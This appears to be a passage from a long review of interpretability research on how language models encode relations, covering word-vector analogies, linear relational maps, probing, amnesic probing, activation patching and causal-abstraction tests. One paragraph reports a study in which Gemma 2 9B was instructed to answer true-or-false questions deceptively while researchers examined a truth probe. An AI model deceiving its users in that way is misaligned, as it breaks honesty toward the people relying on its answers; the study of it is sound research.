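The idea is older than transformers. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took word vectors from a recurrent network and found that pairs with the same relation differed by roughly the same vector. The step from "apple" to "apples", for instance, was close to the step from "car" to "cars". To complete "man is to king as woman is to …", one computes

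king − man + woman

and looks for the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. Here the result lies very close to "queen". On 8,000 questions about word forms, such as "see is to saw as return is to …", the best vectors gave the right answer 39.6% of the time, while guessing would almost never succeed. The method also worked for some facts about the world. According to *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), Madrid − Spain + France lands closer to "Paris" than to any other word.

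The search for the closest word can succeed even if a relation has no direction of its own in the vector space. The step from "banana" to "bananas" is short, so adding it to "apple" gives a point near "apple", and the nearest other word may well be "apples" whichever way the step points. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) ignored the example pair and returned the nearest neighbour of the third word, such as "apple". For plurals, this was right 70% of the time. Taking the step in the opposite direction was still right 45% of the time.

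The standard procedure also excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. When Linzen allowed them, the method returned the third word in 93% of cases, as if the answer to the example above were "woman". If the step were consistent, reversing the questions should not have changed accuracy, but accuracy on well-known capitals fell from 90% (capital to country) to 53% (country to capital).

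Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found that success on analogy questions depends on how similar the vectors already are. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) concludes that the offsets between paired words' vectors are not alike enough across pairs to support solving analogies by vector arithmetic. Still, nearest neighbours explain only part of the method's success. In Linzen's main comparison, the full method averaged 60% across 14 kinds of question, while choosing the nearest neighbour alone averaged about 24%.

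### From a step to a map

Adding a step moves every word in the same direction by the same amount. A linear map can do more, because it can also stretch, rotate and discard parts of a vector. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such maps inside transformers. They used a scheme called *linear relational embedding* (LRE), which Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton had proposed in the early 2000s. For each relation,

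o ≈ βWs + b

In the text "The capital of France is", s is the activation vector at "France" in a middle layer, and o is the last layer's vector at "is", from which the model produces "Paris". W is a table of numbers, b is a constant vector, and β is a number that scales W's contribution. All three are the same for every country.

Hernandez and colleagues did not train W on labels, as one would train a probe. They calculated it from the model itself. Everything the model does between s and o is some complicated function, F. The Jacobian of F at France, J, is a table that gives, for each number in s and each number in o, how fast the second changes when the first changes slightly. For a country with a vector near France's, therefore,

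F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

where s₀ is the vector for France. Multiplying out gives Js plus a constant, F(s₀) − Js₀. Hernandez and colleagues computed both for eight examples of a relation and averaged them to get W and b. The vectors in GPT-J, the six-billion-weight model they mainly studied, have 4,096 numbers, so W has nearly 17 million. They found that W underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another, and corrected for this by setting β above 1 (2.25 in one analysis).

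To illustrate what each part does, suppose the only possible outputs are four words, and o consists of their scores. If we also subtract the average vector of the eight examples from each country's vector, b is the average output for "The capital of … is".

| Candidate | b | Ws for France | Score if β = 1 | Score if β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Rome | 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
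| French | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Italian | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The constant gives capitals higher scores than languages, and happens to score "Rome" higher than "Paris". When β is 1, the constant outweighs the information about France, and the map's answer is "Rome". When β is 3, the answer is "Paris". For Italy, W would instead add 0.8 to "Rome" and "Italian", and the answer would correctly be "Rome".

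### Which relations have a good map?

*Faithfulness* is the share of new subjects for which the first token of the map's top answer matches the first token of the model's. Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, including facts about people and places, common sense, word forms and gender stereotypes. For 48% of these relations, the map matched the model on a majority of subjects.

A map that only added a constant vector, as in the word-vector analogies, did worse, as did an LRE applied to the subject's embedding before any layer had processed it. The early layers evidently add facts about the subject to its vector, and the map depends on more than the word's identity.

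Some relations had no good map. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The map from tasks to the tools used for them, a functional relation, also did poorly. The 47 relations include category membership but not the relation of part to whole. An LRE would be poorly suited to that relation because it gives one top answer for each subject, and a wheel can be part of a car, a bicycle or a cart.

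When a relation has a good map, the map can reveal knowledge that a test of the model's output would miss. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, then had it complete the sentence a third time. It gave the true answer 2% of the time. But when they applied the relation's map to the vector at the last mention of the subject ("England"), the true answer came first 54% of the time and was in the top three 71% of the time.

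They also used the maps to edit vectors. To switch the model's answer about Miles Davis's instrument from trumpet to guitar, they ran the map backwards to find what change in his vector should produce the new answer, then made that change. The success rate of such edits, which they call *causality*, was high for many relations and correlated closely with faithfulness. So the model reads these facts from the subject's vector. However, the edit changes what the vector contains about Miles Davis, and its success is little evidence of how the model represents playing an instrument.

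### Applying a map to the wrong subjects

If a map captures one relation in particular, it should fail on the subjects of another. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, tested this by *cross-evaluation*. They applied every relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and measured how often the result was correct for the second relation. (They counted matches with the true answer, whereas Hernandez and colleagues had counted matches with the model's.)

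On the original 47 relations, most maps worked best on their own relation's subjects, but several scored above 0.7 on another relation's. Christ and colleagues then built a set of 79 relations with more overlap in meaning. The maps formed blocks whose members were largely interchangeable, and they scored zero on subjects from blocks with nothing in common with their own. One block held the maps for the gender stereotypically associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic, which all scored around 0.65 on each other's subjects. The occupation map scored higher on characteristics than the characteristic map did. Another block contained relations whose answer is a country, such as the country of a landmark and the country where people speak a language. The same blocks appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

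Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps are "property extractors". On this view, a map for landmarks and a map for languages both extract something like "country of X", and neither represents how the subject and the country are connected. The map from a word to its first letter even worked for superlatives, probably because "cold" and "coldest" begin with the same letter.

This is good evidence that the maps are less specific to particular relations than their names suggest, but they may still contain some information specific to those relations. A landmark is usually associated with only one country, so a map that extracts the country gets a perfect score whether or not it distinguishes "is located in" from "is popular with tourists from". A better test would use the same subjects and two relations with the same type of answer, such as a country's capital and its largest city.

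Christ and colleagues also compressed the maps. Storing the 47 maps for GPT-J separately takes about 788 million numbers. Their alternative uses one small shared table, and three further tables that shrink the vectors for the subject, the relation and the answer to fit it. If it shrinks subjects and answers from 4,096 numbers to 100 and relations to 8, it needs

4,096 × (100 + 8 + 100) + 100 × 8 × 100 ≈ 932,000

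numbers in all. Networks with less than a million numbers were more faithful than the separate Jacobian maps, which averaged 0.41. This comparison favours the networks, because Christ and colleagues trained them on correct answers, while each Jacobian map came from eight examples. The compression is also weaker evidence for property extraction than the cross-evaluation. It worked well on the original 47 relations, which overlap little, so the maps must share some structure that has nothing to do with common properties.

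The compressed maps scored an average of 0.42 across the 79 relations on subjects held out of training, compared with 0.30 for always giving a relation's most common answer. They beat that baseline on 49 relations, tied on 8 and did worse on 22. When Christ and colleagues held out whole relations, the network succeeded only on those so close to a training relation that the two maps were practically interchangeable.

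Arithmetic was an exception. After training on relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 3", the network produced maps for unseen additions and subtractions that were right 96% of the time on average. Extracting a broad property can't explain this, since 13 has to lead to 19 under "plus 6" and to 10 under "minus 3". The vectors for the relations contained enough information to construct the right map. It is unclear why this worked for arithmetic and not for facts. Christ and colleagues suggest that the method requires a denser sample of relations, with maps that vary in a regular way.

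### Why do some relations work better than others?

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), Merullo, Smith and colleagues found that linear maps work best for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training text. They counted co-occurrences in the roughly two trillion tokens used to train OLMo, an open model, and compared each relation's average count with how often edits based on its map succeeded. The correlation was 0.82 for co-occurrence, 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone, and 0.59 for the frequency of the object alone. In the OLMo model with seven billion weights, relations consistently had a nearly perfect map once their pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average, whether that happened early or late in training. In the smaller OLMo, the threshold was about 4,000.

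A high-quality map is therefore partly a sign of frequent exposure, but a model can answer correctly without one. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average. Given a few examples, OLMo still named the right constellation 84% of the time, though only 44% of edits succeeded. The model presumably has some other way of retrieving these facts.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. They reproduced the wide spread in faithfulness on OLMo-3-7B, from 87.5% for countries' capitals to 7.5% for people's fathers. The figure for capitals is coarse because only eight countries were left for the test. They then tried to predict each relation's faithfulness using only what the model associates with the subject.

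The researchers put each subject into the neutral prompt "… is known for" and calculated an average Jacobian, much as for an LRE. They applied it to the difference between the subject's vector and the vectors of other subjects of the same type, with no constant added. This *entity lens* ranks the whole vocabulary by what sets that subject apart. The researchers use the relation only after this ranking, when they look up how highly the lens ranked the model's answer to, for example, the question about the capital.

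| Relation | Faithfulness of its LRE | Typical rank of the answer in the entity lens |
|---|---|---|
| City to country | 0.89 | 3 |
| Country to capital | 0.88 | 7 |
| Person to native language | 0.92 | 49 |
| Person to father | 0.07 | 5,100 |
| Company to headquarters | 0.54 | 17,000 |
| Person to university | 0.59 | 24,000 |
| Company to chief executive | 0.05 | 32,000 |

Across 28 relations, the rank correlation (ρ) between the lens score and faithfulness was about 0.74. It rose to 0.78 after controlling for the number of possible answers and how common the words were, since few answers or common words might make a relation easier on both measures. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when any one type of subject, such as people, was left out. In the same model, faithfulness had a correlation of only 0.46 with how often subjects and objects occurred in the same document.

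The prediction fits worst for universities, fathers, mothers and chief executives. The map for universities is much more faithful than the lens predicts, but for 54 of 91 people the model's answer begins with the token "University", so a map can match it without any information about where a person studied. The maps for fathers, mothers and chief executives are even less faithful than the lens predicts, probably because nearly every subject has a different answer.

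The result is also less secure than the correlation of 0.74 suggests. In six other models the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69, and it was lowest in GPT-J, the model in which Hernandez and colleagues made their original discovery. In one Qwen model it varied between 0.24 and 0.73 depending on the wording of the neutral prompt. Within a single relation, the lens poorly predicted which facts the map would get right, with a median correlation of 0.24. Rohweder and colleagues attribute this partly to problems in the dataset, including names that the model confuses with those of more famous people.

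### Where is the relation in the map?

Rohweder and colleagues also ran the test with subjects shared by both relations. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and for which the model named both cities correctly. They combined the constant b from one relation with W from the other. They did the same with 24 athletes, using the sport each athlete plays and their position as the two relations.

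| Relation that supplies b | Subjects | Correct with its own W | Correct with the other relation's W | Correct with W from "is known for" | Correct with b alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

With the constant b for capitals and the W for largest cities, the map still named 12 capitals. Likewise, in the worked example above, W raises the scores of both "Paris" and "French", and b determines whether the answer is a capital or a language. But the real W does depend somewhat on the question, since a W from a prompt about currencies gave only 6 capitals and 5 largest cities. The numbers are small, and the researchers had chosen β after looking at some of the same subjects.

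The constant therefore carries information about the relation that is more specific than "the answer is a city". But being a capital is a property of one thing, like being a category word. The map's score for Paris is roughly the sum of how capital-like Paris is and how strongly it is associated with France. Unlike the word-pair classifiers of 2015, the map has a term that links the two words, but the link seems to be mostly a general association that works for many relations.

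A system that worked only this way should go wrong when a country is strongly associated with another country's capital. The map for OLMo sometimes did, giving Paris for Ivory Coast and Morocco. The model answered correctly in both cases, so it must do something more than the map does. The father and mother relations would have made an even better test, since both answers are people, but the maps for those relations almost never gave the right name.

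The claim that survives is that, by the middle layers, the vector for a subject such as a well-known country, person or company contains many facts about it, which later layers can use. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this, and finds that probes trained on more examples can recover a range of facts about people, companies, buildings and films that were not in their training data. Some failures of LREs may therefore be due to the method rather than to missing information in the vector. But the map's success depends heavily on how well the model has learned the subject and how prominent the fact is. A faithful map from countries to capitals could exist whether the model has a general concept of "capital of" or only strong associations and a way of favouring capitals.

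### Do relations shape the space in some other way?

An LRE maps one vector to another. A relation might instead show up in how whole groups of vectors are arranged. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this in three models, the largest with 32 billion weights.

One study compared expressions for states of water, such as "icy water" and "boiling water", with temperatures in degrees Celsius. For each domain, it computed the steps between members and measured how similar each step was to every other. It then compared the two patterns of similarity, which is representational similarity analysis applied to steps. If the patterns match, the step from icy to boiling water resembles the step from cold to hot water about as much as the step from 1 to 100 °C resembles the step from 8 to 55 °C. In Gemma 2 2B, the two patterns had a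 rank correlation of 0.62, while randomly reassigning the water words gave 0.31 on average and rarely more than 0.41. The texts used to obtain the vectors for the water words contained no numerical temperatures.

Corresponding steps in the two domains pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.07. The 2013 method would have found nothing here, so weak shared directions are not good evidence that the geometry contains no information about relations. Cowley and colleagues found similar agreement for three metaphors, pairing words about war with words about argument, food with ideas, and size with importance.

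It is less clear that these patterns reflect relations. Temperature and size are ordered scales. If a model arranges each scale along a similar curve from low to high, the patterns of steps will match, and shuffling the words will destroy the match, even if nothing in the model connects boiling water to 100 °C. War and argument are not scales, but the words in both domains vary in hostility, which could have a similar effect. The result for food and ideas lost statistical significance at one layer when the researchers removed a single unreliable pair.

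The comparison closest to Gentner's account of analogy gave the weakest result. Cowley and colleagues compared five professions with the same six roles. For example, doctor, patient and clinic correspond to lawyer, client and law firm. Only 2 of the 10 pairs of professions matched better than chance. They suggest that the professions are so similar that other connections between them obscure the shared roles, and six roles also give the test little statistical power. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the models use any of these arrangements.

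## Does the model use the relation that can be decoded?

A language model does not always use the relation that can be decoded from it. Its vectors contain some information that plays no part in its answers, and a probe can recover that information as easily as the rest. By changing the vectors and observing the output, researchers have located parts of models that produce the right answer for opposites, categories and several other relations. But in the study that most directly compared use with abstraction, the parts that most affected the answer were not the ones that represented the relation most abstractly.

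### Information that nothing depends on

Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, according to Barez and colleagues, and researchers used it to find many kinds of information inside networks. When a probe succeeded, many researchers took this as a sign that the network relied on the information the probe had found. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this inference by training networks on tasks for which a given property was useless.

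Networks were trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Some were trained only on sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help them choose an answer. Others were trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. The researchers then trained probes to tell past from present. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training, where guessing would give 50%. The probe could not have reached these scores by memorising verbs, because the verbs in its test data did not appear in its training data.

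Most of the information about tense came from the word embeddings, which had been trained earlier on other text. When the networks started with random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, again with hardly any difference between the two versions. Nothing in the new task required the networks to discard the tense information already in the trained embeddings.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random place in half the strings. The "c" had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller vectors retained less of this information.

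These networks were small and older than transformers. A large language model has a further reason to carry information it doesn't use in a given sentence, since it has to predict every kind of word. Recording that a wheel is part of a car might help it predict later words like "removed" or "attached", even if it doesn't use this information to complete "A wheel is part of a".

### Removing a property

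Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a direct test. If a model uses a property, deleting it from the vectors should make the model's predictions worse. They train a linear probe for the property, take the direction w that the probe reads (scaled to length 1), and subtract the vector's component along it:

h′ = h − (w·h)w

In the invented table from the first section, the probe uses only x₁, so w is (1, 0). Removing this direction changes the vectors for "wheel, car" and "taxi, vehicle" from (1, 6) and (−1, 6) to (0, 6). The two are now identical, so no probe can distinguish the part–whole pair from the other. In real vectors, other directions usually still contain traces of the property, so the researchers train a new probe, remove its direction too, and repeat until a linear probe does no better than always choosing the most common label.

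Deleting any large number of directions damages a model, so the researchers also delete the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives results for BERT's last layer, whose vectors have 768 dimensions. The input included the word BERT had to predict, which is why its accuracy was about 94% before any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction after random deletion | Word prediction after deleting the property |
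|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role in the sentence | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |

Part of speech is the clearest case of information that the model uses, because deleting it harmed prediction far more than deleting random directions did. Deleting information about where phrases start did no harm, although that information was easy to decode. Across six properties, a small sample, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with the property's importance for prediction.

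The result for grammatical role is hard to interpret because deleting any 738 of the 768 directions ruins the model. Elazar and colleagues also gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its final step. Accuracy returned to 97% for part of speech but only to 74% for grammatical role, so the deletion had removed other information as well.

The conclusion about phrase boundaries also needs qualifying. Earlier layers may have finished using them before the last layer. And when BERT could not see the word, as in its pretraining, deleting information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.5%. The information had little effect there too, but it may have had some.

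In *Decodability is Not Causality*, a newer study, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for idle information at a finer scale. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and studied a probe for truth in the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of relatively few directions, or features, chosen from thousands. They ranked the features once by how closely each matched the probe's direction, and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

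Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random features flipped 1%. When the researchers chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, with 12% flipped for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features. The probe's direction therefore mixed features that mattered a lot to the answer with others that mattered less. This probe was for truth, but a probe for parthood could easily have the same problem.

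### Patching an antonym prompt

Deleting information shows whether a model needs it. *Activation patching* can show whether a particular part of the model is enough to bring back a correct answer. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, illustrate it with two prompts:

| Version | Examples in the prompt | Word to complete |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | hot → cold, big → small | clean → |
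| Corrupted | house → cold, eagle → small | clean → |

The examples in the clean prompt show that the task is to give an opposite, so the model should answer "dirty". The corrupted prompt has the same layout and answers, but its pairs have no consistent relation, so the prompt provides little evidence for "dirty".

The parts to be tested are attention heads. The attention part of each layer consists of many heads that work in parallel, and each adds its own vector to the running total. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them. The procedure for one head is as follows:

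1. Run the model on many clean prompts and average the head's output at the last token. Averaging removes much of what is specific to the words in any one prompt.
2. Run the model on a corrupted prompt and record the probability of "dirty".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace this head's output with the average from step 1. Leave everything else alone and let the later layers continue from there.
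4. Subtract the first probability from the second.

The result is the head's *indirect effect*:

indirect effect = P("dirty" | corrupted prompt, head replaced) − P("dirty" | corrupted prompt)

Suppose the probability of "dirty" is 0.03 on the corrupted prompt and 0.25 after the replacement, so the indirect effect is 0.22. Since the corrupted prompt no longer shows the relation, the head's output must have supplied useful information from the clean examples. The researchers average this effect over many prompts for each head. Most heads have an effect of about zero, and a few have a large one.

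### Function vectors and concept vectors

Opiełka and colleagues used patching to find out whether the heads that produce the answers represent relations abstractly. They tested seven relations: opposites, synonyms, categories (apple and fruit), causes and effects (rain and wet), translation, past tenses and plurals. They used 50 prompts for each relation in each of three formats, 1,050 in total: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

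They ranked each model's heads in two ways. The first ranking used the average indirect effect. The summed outputs of its top few heads form a *function vector*, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024. The second ranking used representational similarity analysis, with the limits described earlier, to find heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, whatever their format. The summed outputs of its top heads form a *concept vector*.

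Function vectors depended heavily on format. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from prompts with the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even across different relations. Two vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal if one came from an open-ended prompt and the other from a multiple-choice prompt. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation but retained some information about format, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55 within a question type.

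No head was in the top five on both lists in any of the four models. This is weak evidence that the mechanisms are separate, because two unrelated lists of five would rarely share a head when there are a thousand or more to choose from. Longer lists are more informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, 28 heads were in the top 100 on both lists, compared with about 10 expected by chance. So the rankings are related, but most heads that rank highly on one do not rank highly on the other.

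To test what the vectors do, the researchers added them to the model's own vector at one layer:

h ← h + αv

where v is a function or concept vector and α sets its strength. The prompts were deliberately ambiguous. Each contained three examples of one relation and two of English-to-French translation, followed by a new word. Models tended to translate the new word, and the aim was to push them towards the other relation.

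In one prompt, the other relation was opposites and the new word was "salty". Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% probability to the first token of "salé", the French translation, and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which token gained most after the researchers added each vector.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English prompts | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
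| Open-ended French prompts | "su", up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple-choice prompts | an opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

"Su" is presumably the start of "sucré", French for "sweet". "Dou", as in "doux", came second with a gain of 27 points. The bracket appears because answers to the multiple-choice questions look like "(d)". The function vectors thus carried the language or layout of their source as well as the relation, whereas all three concept vectors led to the same English word.

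This example makes concept vectors look stronger than they usually are. The researchers had tuned α and the number of heads on prompts about opposites, and the table uses the best layer for each vector. Across the other relations and models, function vectors generally had a larger effect when the source and the test prompt shared a format. The effects of concept vectors were smaller but persisted more reliably when the format changed. In prompts with no examples, concept vectors had almost no effect. They seem to strengthen a relation that the prompt already suggests, while function vectors can set up the task even when the prompt doesn't suggest it.

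Another experiment gives better evidence that concept vectors are abstract. Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts that mixed pairs of Spanish opposites with Spanish-to-English translations, then added a concept vector taken from English prompts. This raised the probability of the Spanish opposite, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). The vector had contributed something like "give the opposite", while the prompt determined the language.

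### Being used and being abstract

A claim that a model answers using an abstract concept therefore requires evidence that a head affects the answer and that its output stays the same across wordings. Patching can show the first, and similarity analysis can show the second. Neither result implies the other, because a head can affect the answer even if its output changes completely with the wording, and a head's output can stay the same even if later layers don't use it. In this study, the two results mostly came from different heads.

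Patching within a single format could favour heads that are specific to that format, so the researchers took outputs from prompts in one format and inserted them into corrupted prompts in another, in all six combinations. They found several of the same function-vector heads and none of the top five concept-vector heads. But transfers into multiple-choice prompts had tiny effects, at most 0.02, so they provide little evidence about what drives answers there.

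In the reverse transfer, however, replacing one head's output with its average from multiple-choice prompts could raise the probability of the right answer to an open-ended English prompt by as much as 0.23. So function-vector heads carry some information about the relation that works in another format, even though their outputs in the two formats point in almost unrelated directions. As with clustering, low similarity does not show that nothing is shared. Later layers may be able to read the relation from both directions.

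The evidence that concept-vector heads play no causal role is also limited. Patching replaced one head at a time, so it would miss heads that matter only in combination, or whose effect depends on another head acting on their output. And the steering results show that later layers respond to concept vectors when the signal is strong enough.

Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations. Concept-vector heads might detect the relation, and function-vector heads might then apply it in the required format. Or the concept-vector heads might be a backup that normally contributes little. One could distinguish these explanations by disabling the concept-vector heads and recording the function-vector heads' output and the model's answers. If the concept-vector heads detect the relation for the function-vector heads, both the output and the answers should get worse in every format. If they are a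 backup, little should change until the function-vector heads are disabled too. The study did not examine how the two groups interact, so it is still unclear which explanation is right.

### Opposites in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. They found that the model uses features for giving an opposite and for the idea of smallness. Many of these features were active in all three languages, so they were to some degree abstract. Other features were specific to the language of the answer.

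The researchers then swapped each component separately. When they suppressed the features for opposites and put in features for synonyms, the model gave a word similar to "small" in the language of the prompt. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", it answered with the word for "cold". These results are much more informative than a drop in accuracy, because each swap produced the specific new answer that we would expect if the model combines an operation, a word and a language.

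This result doesn't contradict the finding about function vectors. The three prompts were translations of one open-ended sentence, so the experiment varied the language but not the type of question. Function vectors differed most between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. A useful follow-up would test whether the features for opposites that the English, French and Chinese sentences share are also active when a model has to choose between four options.

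### Features for general and specific words

The same kind of evidence is harder to find for category membership. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, combined probes with interventions to study synonyms, opposites, hypernyms (more general terms, such as "animal" for "dog") and hyponyms (more specific terms, such as "beagle" for "dog"). They took 1,000 pairs of each kind from WordNet, a lexical database, along with 1,000 unrelated pairs, placed the words in neutral sentences, and used a lexical split. On Llama 3.1 8B, at the best layer for each relation, the probe correctly classified 98% of opposites, 84% of hyponyms, 75% of hypernyms and 74% of synonyms.

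They also reversed the two words in each hierarchical pair, which turns a hypernym pair into a hyponym pair and vice versa. A probe that had learned the direction of the relation should do as well as before. Accuracy fell from 88% to 81% for pairs that began as hypernyms, and from 89% to 65% for pairs that began as hyponyms. The probe was evidently sensitive to direction, but it also relied on something else, perhaps the kinds of words common in each set.

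For the intervention, Diera and Scherp used a sparse autoencoder and selected, for each relation, the 256 features with the most weight in the probe. They inserted these features into the vectors for unrelated pairs and removed them from the vectors for pairs that had the relation.

| Relation | Rise in unrelated pairs given this label after insertion | Pairs that lost the correct label after removal |
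|---|---|---|
| Hypernym | 69 points | 35% |
| Hyponym | 75 points | 41% |
| Opposite | 79 points | 62% |
| Synonym | 66 points | 24% |

They conclude that the model encodes hypernymy redundantly, which makes it easy to add and hard to remove, while hyponymy depends on a more compact set of features. The two relations differ only slightly in how many pairs lost the correct label, so the conclusion rests more on the probe's margin in favour of that label, which fell by 0.18 for hypernyms and 0.94 for hyponyms on a standardised scale.

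Every figure in the table describes the probe's decisions, not the model's output. Diera and Scherp chose features that the probe weighted heavily, then showed that changing them changes the probe's decisions. Changing random features had less than a tenth of the effect, so the result isn't trivial, but it does not show that Llama uses the features to answer anything. Diera and Scherp acknowledge this and propose measuring the effect on the next word in future work. If adding the hypernym features made Llama continue "dog" with "animal" instead of "beagle", that would be evidence that it uses them.

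### Incomplete and messy interventions

An intervention can also fail to make the intended change. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested several methods on BERT, using sentences like "The boy with the keys ___ the door". BERT should assign a higher probability to "locks" than to "lock" because "boy" is singular, regardless of the plural "keys". A perfect edit to the subject's number would completely change how BERT represents that number without affecting how it represents the number of "keys".

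The researchers call the first requirement completeness and the second selectivity. (This is not the selectivity of control tasks.) They measure both with separate probes and combine them as

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

so a method scores well only if it satisfies both.

| Method, at BERT's last layer | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
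| Linear change from singular to plural or the reverse | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Nonlinear change (best of three methods) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Linear removal, as in amnesic probing | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Another method of linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Earlier critics, including Kumar and colleagues in 2022, worried that removal methods mainly damage other, correlated information. In this test the removal methods were fairly selective, and their main fault was leaving much of the target information in place. The nonlinear changes did the most damage to other information at the last layer, although they were the most reliable methods in layers 1 to 9.

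Incomplete removal weakens a negative result from amnesic probing. If deleting phrase boundaries doesn't affect BERT's predictions, BERT may not use them, or it may still have access to them in a form that linear probes miss. Canby and colleagues offer a partial defence of the removal methods. English has no nouns that are neither singular nor plural, so nobody can train a probe on vectors without number, and probes may therefore misjudge them. For the same reason, replacing one relation with another is probably a better experiment than trying to erase it, since a model often encounters "is a kind of" and "is part of" but never a sentence in which two things are connected in no particular way.

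### Can an intervention find an algorithm that isn't there?

Some researchers go further and test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. A simple algorithm for our prompts might store the relation in one variable and the word in another, then look up the answer. If we run it on two prompts and copy the relation variable from one run to the other, we can calculate what the new answer should be. We can then make the corresponding swap in the network and see whether it gives the same answer. (The next section describes such swaps in questions about family trees.)

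Nobody knows in advance where a network stores these variables, so researchers train an *alignment map*, a function that translates activation vectors into a new set of numbers, some of which stand for the variable. They swap those numbers and translate the result back into activation vectors. The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test becomes uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Under certain assumptions, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the task. The main ones are that no two inputs produce the same vector at any layer, and that for each possible output, some vector at every layer would lead to it.

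This is roughly because, if every input produces a different vector, the vector identifies the input. An unrestricted map can in effect look up which two inputs were involved in a swap, compute the algorithm's answer, and output a vector that makes the network give that answer. The map then performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

The experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. When a prompt says that Juana and Kristi find a mango and then ends with "Kristi gave it to", the model should answer "Juana". Sutter and colleagues used the Pythia family of language models to test an algorithm whose one variable records the order in which the names appear. With a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map, the swaps gave the predicted answer almost every time, even in models with random weights, which could not do the task.

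### Restrictions that make the test informative

Restricting the map to linear functions helped. In the largest Pythia model tested, which has 410 million weights, a linear map approached a perfect score only as the model learned the task during training. Testing on names that were not in the data used to fit the map also helped, as a lexical split does for a probe. The flexible map scored poorly on those names.

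Neither restriction is a guarantee. Sutter and colleagues point out that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may learn part of the task itself. *Parasite Features*, a 2026 paper, shows in theory and in experiments that linear maps can link causally unrelated features to imitate the variable researchers are looking for. With a more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject could even appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. But finding such an imitation doesn't prove that the real variable is absent, since the model might represent it nonlinearly. Limiting a test to linear maps therefore makes positive results more credible but also makes the test miss some mechanisms.

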